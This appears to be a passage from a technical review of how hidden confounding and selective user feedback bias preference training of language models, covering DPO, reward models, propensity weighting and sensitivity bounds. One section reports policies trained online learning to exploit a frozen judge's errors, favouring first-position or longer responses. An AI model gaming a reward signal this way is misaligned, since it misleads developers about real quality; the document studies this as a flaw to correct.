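In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the evidence against offline training concerns DPO and similar losses, which have faults of their own. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that such losses can't improve a model where it is weak without making it worse where it was already ideal. Training offline with their alternative loss raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.7% to 20.3%. This supports their argument, although the DeepMind team still found an advantage for online training on most datasets when using a different loss. They add that online methods often reuse offline losses, and that offline training is simpler and easier to afford.

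The cost of online reinforcement learning matters most when each response takes a long time to produce. To avoid this cost, *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train an agent for long research tasks. It samples several attempts at each task, pairs the two best with the two worst, and trains on about 21,000 pairs. DPO also remains a common intermediate stage. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), it gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point than supervised fine-tuning alone.

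### The same labels carry the same confounding

DPO and the reward model in RLHF both fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same labels. With unlimited data and exact optimization, both methods produce the same policy, which reflects any bias that confounding has added to the rewards. In the invented goodbye example, that policy would say goodbye far too often.

Practical evidence supports this for each method separately. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models exploit spurious correlations with length and sycophancy. For DPO, Moya and colleagues describe how a spurious feature can gain weight either because it is more common in winning responses or because it varies together with a feature that people care about. More data from the same source removes neither effect. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization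 for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that DPO amplifies such correlations when time, popularity or exposure affects both the inputs and the preference labels. The RLHF optimum amplifies them in the same way, since its formula also divides the reward gap by β.

Loghmani tested DPO on forum votes and reinforcement learning with a reward model on simulated headlines, but the tasks were too different to compare the two methods. Comparing both methods on the same confounded labels, with a known correct answer, would be better evidence.

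Curci and colleagues studied a confounder that developers create themselves. Some build preference pairs without a judge by asking a large and a small model the same question and always treating the large model's response as the winner. The choice of model then determines both the style of a response and its label. If the large model uses a stylistic feature with probability p_c and the small one with probability p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the winner with accuracy

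½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the large model used bullet points in 70% of its responses and the small one in 40%, bullet points alone would identify the winner 65% of the time. More pairs from the same two models would not change that. A formatting difference can also average out overall but remain within each subject, for example if the large model uses more headings for code and fewer for maths.

Training a small OLMo 2 model on preference pairs from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Using pairs from only two models lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points across several choices of the two models. These datasets differ in both the judge and the number of models, but using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested, which suggests that style was partly responsible.

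Sampling both responses from the current model would break this link between model and style, but the new pairs would still need labels. A reward model trained on the original pairs would bring the style bias back.

The goodbye example shows how the repairs handle an unrecorded confounder. The table gives the goodbye's chance of winning under each fitted model and the resulting goodbye rate at β = 0.5.

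| Training | Fitted chance that the goodbye wins | Goodbye rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the log | 72% | 63% |
| Reward model from the log, then on-policy training | 72% | 63% |
| DPO with importance weights | 72% | 63% |
| DPO with an error term for each pair, λ = 0.5 | 81% | 82% |
| Half logged pairs, half randomized pairs | 53% | 24% |
| Randomized pairs only | 34% | 6% |

The importance weights change nothing because every pair contains one goodbye and one other reply to the same prompt, so every pair gets the same weight. To fix the problem, the weights would have to depend on how likely a goodbye was for each user. Dividing by 0.8 for leaving users and 0.05 for staying users would recover the true heart rate of 7.6% after a goodbye, but the log doesn't record who was leaving.

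The error terms make the problem worse. They discount pairs that contradict the general pattern, on the assumption that bad labels are rare exceptions. Here the confounding created the general pattern, so the terms discount the pairs in which the goodbye loses. The calculation leaves out the pessimistic term and the length penalty. The pessimistic term would keep the model closer to the log's 20% goodbye rate, much as a higher β would, but it could not reverse the preference.

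With enough ties, the fitted effect would approach zero and the goodbye rate would return to the reference model's 20%. This is a large improvement, but goodbyes actually reduce hearts, and ties would erase that effect too. Someone would also have to suspect goodbyes already.

### On-policy training with a frozen judge

On-policy sampling improves the coverage of the language model's training by providing feedback on the responses it now writes, but it adds no information about how people would react to them, because the reward model is still based entirely on the old human data. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy model became less accurate as the responses moved away from the stored pairs. Meta's frozen reward model, which apparently overvalued farewells in contexts with few examples, had the same weakness.

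There is also evidence that policies trained on-policy learn to exploit a judge's errors. The DeepMind team's preference models scored the first response in a pair slightly higher, even after training with the responses in random order. Policies trained online exploited this bias so easily that the team had to score every pair in both orders and use the difference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, responses grew longer over time because the frozen reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

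Online DPO on instruction-following prompts alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The drop may be due to the lack of maths prompts in training as well as errors in the reward model. Training on both kinds of prompt, with a program checking the maths answers, raised accuracy to 57.3%.

This evidence doesn't prove that online training makes confounding worse. At equal distance from the starting model, the DeepMind online models were better by the golden standard. But a more efficient optimizer may get closer to an optimum that is partly due to confounding. In Loghmani's forum study, DPO used "Happy Monday!" less often than the theoretical optimum, so a more efficient method could have used it even more.

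A researcher could test this on that dataset with little compute by fitting a reward model to the same pairs, training a language model on-policy with it, and counting the greetings in the model's outputs when its KL divergence matches the DPO model's.

### Where new labels come from

New human judgments can remove the confounding if the responses people see are chosen at random, and even a small sample can reveal a large error in a huge log. Suppose the developer notices the high goodbye rate and shows users a goodbye and another reply side by side. Goodbyes would win 32% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Most comparisons would not have one, so the developer would need about 330 in total for an 80% chance of detecting that the goodbye win rate is below one half.

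Sampling replies from the current model does not guarantee that they are randomly assigned given the training record. Suppose the model sees the whole conversation, as the original assistant did, but the record again contains only "thanks". Pairs with one goodbye and one other reply would then come disproportionately from leaving users, who don't mind goodbyes. If the model said goodbye as often as that assistant, goodbyes would win 41% of the decided pairs instead of 32%. The replies would still be ranked correctly because each user compares both, but the estimate would be too favourable to goodbyes. Comparing single reactions from different users would restore the full confounding.

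In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues, models or programs labelled the new responses, so the experiments don't test the benefit of new human labels. The argument for human labels rests on random assignment. Even with random assignment, features that occur together are still hard to separate, and people may approve of things that are bad for them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference data through targeted interventions that control hidden factors, instead of gathering whatever users happen to write and rate.

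Reactions from ordinary users are cheaper, but random assignment only partly solves the problem when users decide whether to react. Suppose a warm reply and a blunt reply each satisfy half the people who see them. If 10% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate the warm reply, while 5% and 10% rate the blunt one, then 67% of the warm reply's ratings are positive, compared with 33% of the blunt reply's, even though both satisfy users equally often. Frequent updates, like those of Cursor's Composer, keep the ratings current but do not correct this difference.

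An AI judge rates every response, which avoids that problem. If the judge is given only the recorded text, its label also can't depend on a user's unrecorded plans or mood. This removes one of the two links that make a variable a confounder. But the label then also omits information that should count, such as whether the reply met that user's needs.

The judge's own biases then affect every label. Curci and colleagues cite evidence that a response's length, its formatting and the judge's similarity to the model that wrote it can sway AI judges. A judge may also have learned confounded associations from human preference data during training. Different judges can also rank training methods differently. In Lanchantin and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, an older version of GPT-4 scored online DPO above GRPO (62.8 to 59.1), while GPT-4o scored GRPO above online DPO (54.3 to 50.4).

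A developer could check the AI judge for consistent errors by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs, then comparing the two sets of choices separately for features such as length, headings and farewells.

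## Clicks, copies and upvotes: correcting for who leaves feedback

Most users never react to a chatbot's answers. Meta AI's users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and we have little reason to think those few people were typical.

Some recent methods correct for this selective feedback by estimating the probability that a response gets a reaction. Researchers often call this probability the propensity, but the same word is used for the probability that the logging policy shows people a given response. Correcting for which responses people see does not fix errors in modeling which of those they rate, or vice versa.

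### Weighting the few who react

Inverse propensity weighting counts each rating 1/p times, where p is the feedback propensity of that response. If y is 1 for a positive rating and 0 for a negative one, and N is the number of responses in the log, with or without ratings, the estimated approval rate is

(1/N) Σ_rated y/p

A response enters the sum with probability p and contributes y/p when it does, so on average it contributes y, as it would if everyone left a rating.

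Suppose a log has 10,000 responses, half factual answers and half casual chat. People rate the factual answers fairly often but almost never rate the chat.

| Response | Number | Users who approve | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 1,000 | 800 | 5 |
| Casual chat | 5,000 | 40% | 0.2% | 10 | 4 | 500 |

True approval is 60%, but about 80% of the ratings (804 of 1,010) are positive. Weighting 800 of the positive ratings by 5 and the other 4 by 500 gives (800 × 5 + 4 × 500)/10,000 = 60%, the true rate.

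However, the four positive chat ratings supply a third of that total. If the log had happened to contain two of them, the estimate would be 50%, and with six it would be 70%. Across many such logs, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 10 percentage points, nearly all of it from chat. Capping the weights at 50 and dividing by their sum would make the estimate much steadier but move it to 76%, most of the way back to the uncorrected figure. With a reaction rate like Meta's, a typical weight would be about 1,000.

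### CausalRM: noisy reactions from people with strong feelings

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. It addresses both mistaken reactions and people's tendency to react mostly to responses they feel strongly about.

For the mistakes, CausalRM replaces the ordinary loss with one that should equal, on average, the loss on error-free labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, write out a loss of this type. Let μ be the chance that a satisfied user's label appears as negative, and ν the chance that a dissatisfied user's label appears as positive. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary losses for a positive and a negative label, the corrected losses are

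positive label: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)
negative label: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, a positive label costs 1.14ℓ₁ − 0.14ℓ₀. The subtracted part cancels, on average, what the wrong labels add. Combining this with the weights gives a loss of the form

L = (1/N) Σ_rated (corrected loss)/p

This is unbiased if the error rates and the propensities are right and every response has some chance of being rated. Pan and colleagues note that one generally can't determine the error rates from noisy feedback alone. If 62% of a response's labels are positive, it may have satisfied 62% of users, or only 46%, with 30% of the dissatisfied users pressing the wrong button.

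Their own method therefore needs some clean labels, from experts or repeated annotation, to estimate the error rates. In tests with simulated errors, they set aside 5% of the training data as clean. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness scores, the method raised R² (the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain) from −0.19 with ordinary training to 0.34. CleanRM doesn't deal with missing feedback, though.

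Wang and colleagues report that CausalRM improved language models' results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. These large gains don't establish that the propensities would be right for real users. Strong feelings are especially hard to correct for, because two people can feel differently about the same text. In the earlier example of a warm and a blunt reply, satisfied readers were twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate the warm reply. A propensity that depends only on the prompt and response gives all the warm reply's ratings the same weight, so the reply's estimated approval stays at 67% instead of falling to the true 50%.

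### ImplicitRM: when silence can mean anything

Copying an answer suggests that the user liked it, but not copying it may mean dislike, indifference or no need for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM for such data, which has no clear negative examples, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). They assume that a user copies an answer only if they are both satisfied and inclined to act. These two conditions divide the log into four groups, and copying identifies only the group that meets both.

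Two small networks read the prompt and response. One estimates s, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates a, the probability that the user is inclined to act. These are the estimated shares of each group among responses that nobody copied:

| User | Share of uncopied responses |
|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to act | 0 (these users copy) |
| Dissatisfied and inclined to act | (1 − s)a / (1 − sa) |
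| Satisfied and not inclined to act | s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) |
| Dissatisfied and not inclined to act | (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa) |

The loss for the satisfaction network, which becomes the reward model, is

L = −(1/N) Σ [w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

where w is 1 for a copied response and s(1 − a)/(1 − sa) for an uncopied one. The other network's loss has the same form, with s and a exchanged. The propensity a thus determines how much silence counts. If s is 50% and 90% of satisfied users copy answers to factual questions, the lack of a copy lowers the probability of satisfaction to 9%. In casual chat, where perhaps 10% copy, it lowers it only to 47%.

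Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the estimated group shares are correct. But the log determines only the product s · a. A 5% copy rate could mean that half of users are satisfied and a tenth are inclined to act, or the reverse. In the first case, the average w is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 50%, so training leaves s unchanged. In the second, the average is 10%, and training again leaves s unchanged. The networks have the same design and their losses are mirror images, so the losses don't determine which network should measure satisfaction.

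In the experiments, ImplicitRM nevertheless beat all the alternatives on R². "Naive" training treats every silence as dislike.

| Dataset | Naive | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

These datasets contain scores for responses but don't include users who gave no feedback, so Wang and colleagues simulated missing feedback. They converted the scores to yes-or-no labels and made the chance of a reaction depend only on the label. They then hid or restored reactions at random until a chosen share α of the liked responses had one. Because the labels are yes-or-no, every liked response has the same chance of a visible reaction. The benchmark therefore leaves out the difference in feedback rates between factual answers and chat that Wang and colleagues give as their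 reason for estimating propensities.

It also makes naive training look worse than it would be for guiding a language model. With unlimited data, the naive model would predict α for liked responses and 0 for the others, which ranks them perfectly. But R² penalizes predictions on the wrong scale, so if half the responses are liked and α is 0.1, this perfect ranking scores −0.62. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over naive training shrank from about 0.65 at α = 0.1 to 0.10 at α = 0.9, which is consistent with much of the advantage coming from scale.

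The ranking probably improved as well. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, which compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt. The trained model's safety score on WildGuardMix was 0.77 with naive rewards and 0.88 with ImplicitRM's.

In an ablation, freezing the propensity network lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.311 to 0.219. Wang and colleagues conclude that propensities vary between responses, but freezing the network at poor starting values would lower R² even if propensities were the same for every response.

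### Doubly robust estimation

A prediction of approval for every response can make weighting steadier. Doubly robust estimation averages these predictions, g, and uses the weighted ratings to correct them:

(1/N) Σ_all g + (1/N) Σ_rated (y − g)/p

In the example with factual answers and chat, suppose g is 80% for factual answers, which is correct, and 50% for chat, which is too high. The predictions average 65%. At 50%, five of the ten chat ratings should be positive, but only four are. The one missing positive rating has a weight of 500, which lowers the estimate by 5 points to the correct 60%.

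If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the ratings match the predictions on average, so the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 60%. Only one of the two has to be right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, it is 62.5% if the analyst halves the weight for chat and predicts 50% approval. Here the predictions reduce the standard deviation only from about 10 points to 8, because the correction still relies on ten chat ratings.

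Lin and colleagues made an early case for using this approach with language models in 2024. Their propensity is the other kind. It is the probability P_R(X) that an experiment shows a reader the text X, and every reader responds. Causal Preference Optimization (CPO) trains a language model f to maximize

(1/n) Σ (P_f(X)/P_R(X)) · Y

where P_f(X) is the probability that the model writes the text and Y is the reader's response. DR-CPO, the doubly robust version, subtracts a predicted outcome from Y, then adds back the average prediction for texts from a fixed language model, reweighted to match f. Lin and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased if either P_R or the outcome model is correct. In a randomized experiment, the experimenters set P_R themselves, so they can train the outcome model on confounded data without biasing the objective.

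Two details weaken that guarantee in practice. If the experiment draws from a fixed list of texts, P_R is zero for any other text the language model might generate, which violates overlap. Lin and colleagues also found it helpful to estimate P_R with a fine-tuned Llama 2 instead of using the known probabilities, so the accuracy of the weights depended on that estimate.

The experiments tested the methods on hate speech labels and Americans' reactions to texts about the Hong Kong protests. The table gives the expected outcome according to the paper's preferred estimate, which is also the quantity DR-CPO maximizes.

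| Training | Hate speech data | Hong Kong data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the texts only | 0.219 | 24.5 |
| Outcome model only | 0.244 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 26.0 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.2 |

The outcome model improved results only where reactions were easy to predict and otherwise made them worse. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4, DR-CPO beat fine-tuning and the outcome model on the hate speech data, and CPO beat both on the Hong Kong data. GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was weak (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

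Lin and colleagues also report that DR-CPO still performed well under "difficult confounding conditions", which they created by multiplying every Hong Kong outcome by −1 and training the outcome model on the result. Because the model was a linear regression, this exactly reversed its predictions. Training with the outcome model alone gave significantly worse results than before, while DR-CPO improved, an improvement they leave for future work to explain.

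This is a severe test of how DR-CPO handles a bad outcome model, but the weighting half of the method kept the original randomized data with the correct outcomes. No hidden variable influenced which texts people read, and the test did not make the propensities wrong. The result supports combining a small clean experiment with a large doubtful log, but it provides no evidence about how the method would work for a developer who has only the log.

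### When the record omits the reason for reacting

Correcting for selective feedback with estimated propensities works only if the decision to react is unrelated to approval among responses with the same recorded prompt and text. The ImplicitRM proof explicitly assumes this. A user's mood or the stage of the conversation can easily violate the assumption.

Suppose 10,000 users receive the same kind of reply. Half are finishing their conversation and half are in the middle of a task, but the record doesn't show which.

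| User | Number | Approve | Leave a rating | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 5,000 | 80% | 10% | 500 | 400 |
| Mid-task | 5,000 | 40% | 2% | 100 | 40 |

True approval is 60%, but 73% of the ratings are positive. The record contains 600 ratings for 10,000 identical replies, so the estimated propensity to leave a rating is 6% for everyone. All ratings therefore get the same weight, so the weighted estimate is still 73%.

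A doubly robust estimate fails too. The outcome model learns 73% from the same ratings, so comparing its predictions with those ratings yields no correction. The method still works if either the outcome model or the weights are wrong, but here the missing variable biases both. If the record included the stage, the weights would be 10 and 50, and the estimate would be (400 × 10 + 40 × 50)/10,000 = 60%.

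The same dependence appears in theory. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) derives the bias of a doubly robust method for recommender systems that also corrects for labelling errors. The bias has three terms. One shrinks as the estimated propensity approaches the true one, and the other two concern the rates of false negatives and false positives, so estimating the error rates accurately can't make up for a wrong propensity.

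In the example above, the hidden stage affects who rates and what they think, but not which reply they get, so the log has selective feedback without confounding. If the stage also influences the reply, as in the invented goodbye example, the log has both problems. If ImplicitRM correctly estimated in the goodbye example that 30% of satisfied users leave a heart, it would put satisfaction at 81% for goodbyes and 37% for other replies. Under random assignment, the same calculation would give 25% and 47%.

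The published benchmarks don't test for hidden factors that affect whether users react. In the ImplicitRM simulation, the label alone determines the chance of a reaction, so a user's mood or being about to leave has no effect. CleanRM's simulated errors depend on the true label and a model's score for the text. Wang and colleagues evaluated CausalRM on the same three datasets, which don't record users deciding whether to react. A harder benchmark would give each simulated user a mood, left out of the training data, that affects both approval and the chance of reacting, by different amounts for different responses.

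Developers could record more of what drives users' reactions, but some of it is hard to adjust for. For example, a session log shows which turn came last, but the reply may have made the user leave, so adjusting for this could remove part of the reply's real effect. Where the reason for a reaction remains unobserved, an analyst can only bound the error by assuming a limit on how wrong the propensities are. A product team can also ask users to rate randomly chosen turns. Some will ignore the request, but if most answer, the missing ratings can change the average only a little.

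## Sensitivity bounds: how much hidden confounding would overturn a learned preference

Developers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a confounder they can't record would have to be to reverse a conclusion. This shows which conclusions a weak confounder could overturn and which would require a very strong one, but it doesn't recover the true effect of a response.

### The marginal sensitivity model

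The statistician Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. It compares two propensities for a kind of response. The nominal propensity e(x) is how often the response appeared in recorded context x, so an analyst can estimate it from the log. The true propensity e₀(x, u) also depends on the hidden variable u, so the log does not reveal it. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, write the assumption as

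1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x,u) / (1 − e₀(x,u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Learning u can multiply or divide the odds of the response by at most Λ. The model also assumes that x and u together include every confounder. At Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. At Λ = 2, a response that appeared 20% of the time could have had a true propensity from 11% to 33%, depending on u.

The analyst doesn't have to say what u is or how many variables it contains. The model also sets no limit on how strongly u affects people's reactions, so u could completely determine who gives a heart.

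### Bounds for the goodbye example

In the invented goodbye example, the assistant said goodbye in 20% of turns. Users gave hearts to 24.4% of the goodbyes and 11.0% of the other replies, and the record didn't include which users were leaving.

If every reply were a goodbye, the 20% of turns that really had one would contribute 0.2 × 24.4% = 4.88 percentage points to the share of turns that get a heart, whatever the confounding. The other 80% had a different reply, so we don't know how those users would have reacted to a goodbye. Without confounding, they would react like the first group and contribute 0.8 × 24.4% = 19.52 points.

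Inverse propensity weighting shows how wrong this second figure can be. It counts each goodbye 1/e₀ times, which splits into two parts:

1/e₀ = 1 + (1 − e₀)/e₀

The 1 is the turn itself, and the fraction is the number of other turns that it represents. Since the fraction is the inverse of the odds of a goodbye, hidden confounding can make it up to Λ times smaller than the log suggests. The 19.52 points can therefore shrink by a factor of Λ but no further:

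heart rate if every reply were a goodbye ≥ 0.0488 + 0.1952/Λ

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a policy of never saying goodbye. The log supplies 8.8 points directly, and the 2.2 points for the remaining users can grow by a factor of Λ:

heart rate if no reply were a goodbye ≤ 0.088 + 0.022Λ

(Above Λ ≈ 8, this limit becomes 0.288 − 0.178/Λ, because the true propensities must still average 20%.)

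The two limits meet at Λ ≈ 2.2. Goodbyes must get more hearts than other replies if Λ is below this tipping point, but might not if it is above. The last column of this table shows which goodbye rates could be optimal for DPO if β is 0.5 and the reference model produces a goodbye 20% of the time.

| Λ | Hearts if all replies were goodbyes | Hearts if none were | Optimal goodbye rate |
|---|---|---|---|
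| 1 | 24.4% | 11.0% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 17.9–34.2% | 10.3–12.1% | 39–84% |
| 2 | 14.6–43.9% | 9.9–13.2% | 24–93% |
| 3 | 11.4–63.4% | 9.5–15.4% | 11–99% |
| 16 | 6.1–81.1% | 8.9–27.7% | 0.7–99.8% |

The actual confounding in the example is far beyond the tipping point. The assistant said goodbye to 80% of leaving users, which is odds of 4, and the nominal odds are 0.25, so Λ is 16. The true heart rates of 7.6% and 14.0% lie within the bounds in the bottom row, but so do rates that would make goodbyes hugely popular. The developer could have learned from the bounds that the evidence in favour of goodbyes was fragile, but not that goodbyes were a mistake.

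A small amount of hidden confounding could produce this log even if goodbyes had no effect. Suppose 13.7% of users give a heart to every reply and the rest never give one. If the assistant says goodbye to the generous users 36% of the time and to the others 17.5% of the time, the log will show the same heart rates: 24.4% for replies with a goodbye and 11.0% for replies without one.

For two yes-or-no outcomes like these, the tipping point is the ratio of the two approval rates, 24.4/11.0, provided they sum to less than 100%. It is easy to estimate for other logs. In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the tipping point is about 2. A user's sign-off surely changes the odds of a goodbye by more than a factor of 2, although the sign-off was usually in the input to Meta's reward model. In Loghmani's forum data, Monday answers won 51.9%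 of their pairs with answers from other days, so the tipping point is 1.08.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) turns these bounds into a method for learning a policy. Its motivating example is hormone replacement therapy. In an observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but investigators stopped the hormone arm of the parallel clinical trial early because the rate of heart disease was dangerously high. A policy learned from the observational records could have recommended the treatment to the women it harmed.

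Kallus and Zhou start from a baseline policy, such as current practice, and search for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over it, given a limit Λ on hidden confounding. If every alternative might be worse, the method keeps the baseline. They prove that the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The guarantee holds only if the true confounding is within Λ.

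Suppose the baseline in the goodbye example is never to say goodbye. If we assume Λ = 2, switching to goodbyes would gain at least 1.4 points, so the method switches. But that Λ is too low, and the real heart rate falls by 6.4 points. If we assume Λ = 3, switching could lose 4 points, so the method keeps the baseline.

A developer could instead choose the policy with the highest guaranteed heart rate, without comparing it to a baseline. At Λ = 3, the developer would choose always saying goodbye, which guarantees 11.4%, over never saying it, which guarantees 9.5%. The choice reverses only at Λ ≈ 4.4. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two objectives as equivalent, but here they give opposite answers for every Λ between 2.2 and 4.4.

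The difference matters for language models because a developer usually has a working model already. Comparing against that model means keeping its behavior unless the evidence supports a change. The result therefore depends on the baseline, so an assistant that already said goodbye every time would keep doing so at Λ = 3.

### Sharper bounds and better estimates

A bound is sharp if it is the narrowest that the data and the chosen Λ allow. Dorn and Guo showed that an influential earlier method, by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, gives bounds that are too wide because it includes propensities that are inconsistent with the log.

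In their example, half of the people at every recorded score received a treatment. Propensities of one third for people with negative scores and two thirds for everyone else would satisfy a limit of Λ = 2, but they would contradict the data, because two thirds of the people with positive scores would have received the treatment and only half did. The data impose infinitely many constraints of this kind, and Dorn and Guo proved that a single one, based on a quantile of the outcome, captures them all.

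The improvement can be large. In the same example with Λ = 2, the average outcome under treatment must lie between −0.27 and 0.27, while the older interval widens without limit as the recorded scores become more spread out. In the goodbye example, the older method would put the tipping point at about 1.6 instead of 2.2, so a developer might discard a conclusion that deserved more confidence. If the analyst estimates the quantile badly, Dorn and Guo's interval becomes too wide rather than too narrow. Their bounds also apply to yes-or-no outcomes such as hearts, but their statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome and so don't directly cover them.

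Hess and colleagues developed an estimator of the sharp bounds that has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators. They tested it in a simulation where a hidden coin flip affected both the treatment and the outcome. The table shows how much each learned policy improved the outcome compared with assigning treatments at random.

| True confounding (Λ) | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
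|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Λ = 2, ignoring the confounding worked better than either robust method. At Λ = 8, the standard method had lost nearly all its benefit, while the new one kept more than half. Both robust methods had the advantage of being given the true Λ. In another test, where the true value was 7, the new method still beat the standard one when the researchers set Λ as high as 100. Kallus and Zhou's method quickly reverted to its baseline as the Λ setting increased.

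A test on real patient data shows how hard it is to recognize the right setting. Hess and colleagues took data from a randomized stroke trial with four treatment options. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the record. If the four groups began equal in size and half the patients had above-average pressure, this creates confounding of only Λ ≈ 2, but the method performed best at a setting of 24. The best setting can evidently be far from the true Λ, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the trial data to evaluate each policy.

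*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar estimator and treats guaranteed outcomes and guaranteed improvement as separate goals. The paper applies the estimator to two American social programmes. For job training, a standard method recommended treating nearly everyone. The paper's method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but lower previous earnings as it allowed for more confounding. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the standard method enrolled no children, while the paper's method prioritized children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. These results show that allowing for confounding can change who gets a treatment as well as how many people do, but they don't establish which policies were right.

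### A recommender log that passes the usual checks

Recommender systems are closer to chatbots than medicine is, because software chooses what each person sees. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) constructs an example in which one item pleases 70% of users in every group, and another pleases everyone in a niche group and nobody else.

Suppose 40% of users belong to the niche. The recommender uses group membership to show each user the more suitable item 90% of the time, but the log doesn't record that membership. Among users who saw the niche item, 86% liked it, so it looks better than the general one. If everyone saw the niche item, only 40% would like it.

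Jeunen and London simulated two million records of this kind and estimated the propensities by counting how often each item appeared. The resulting estimates favoured the niche item unless the recommender's choices were fairly close to random. Two standard checks on logged data failed to detect the problem. One compares the propensities with each item's observed frequency, but these must match because the propensities were calculated from those frequencies. The other checks that the weights average 1, and Jeunen and London prove that they do even with hidden confounding.

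They did not calculate sensitivity bounds, which would have given a warning. When two approval rates add up to more than 100%, the tipping point for Λ is the ratio of the disapproval rates, here 30%/14%, or about 2.1. The recommender's knowledge of the niche corresponds to Λ ≈ 12. An analyst who knew that the recommender used personal profiles would have had good reason to doubt a conclusion that Λ = 2.1 could overturn.

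### Conversations with several turns

A chatbot makes a series of decisions, and each reply affects what the user writes next. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) distinguishes between hidden variables that change independently at each step and those with memory. For variables without memory, it proves a lower bound on the error that depends on the sensitivity limit and the number of steps. For variables with memory, the error can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A user's expertise, mood or plan to leave usually lasts for several turns, so these variables have memory, and adding up separate bounds for each turn could miss much of the error.

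In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) take a more practical approach that doesn't require a Λ. They train several models that all fit the log, each with a different account of the hidden variable. The models' predictions for a new policy can differ. Pace and colleagues call this variation delphic uncertainty and penalize actions where it is high. More data doesn't reduce it, because the models already make the same predictions about the logged data.

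They tested the method on records from over 33,000 intensive-care stays by hiding variables that the hospital had recorded, then using those variables to evaluate the learned policies. With 14 variables hidden, the learning algorithm's policy scored 62.2 with the penalty and 59.3 without it. With none hidden, the scores were 67.6 and 68.2, a difference within the margin of error.

This approach is limited because nobody can train a model for every possible account. If the chosen models share a mistaken assumption, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small. A bound based on Λ gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every hidden variable within its limit, but it is often too wide to be useful over many steps.

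### Applying the bounds to language models

No published work appears to apply these sensitivity bounds to a reward model or to DPO. Some recent training methods sound similar but address a different uncertainty. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) estimates a range for the reward difference in each pair and trains on a pessimistic value from that range. It sets the width of the range from errors on held-out data, a method called conformal calibration. Held-out pairs from the same log share its confounding, so in the goodbye example they would support the logged reward gap of 0.96, not the causal gap of −0.68.

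The closest work on text is by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They estimate the effect of one feature, such as internet slang, while keeping the mix of other features the same. No summary of a text captures everything, so they bound the error from whatever the summary leaves out:

|error| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting people's reactions, and ν measures the size of the weights, which grows when overlap is poor. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which limit how much the omitted variables could improve the predictions and change the weights. The robustness value is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. Like a tipping point, it marks where the effect could change sign, in this case as a value of the product C_Y · C_D.

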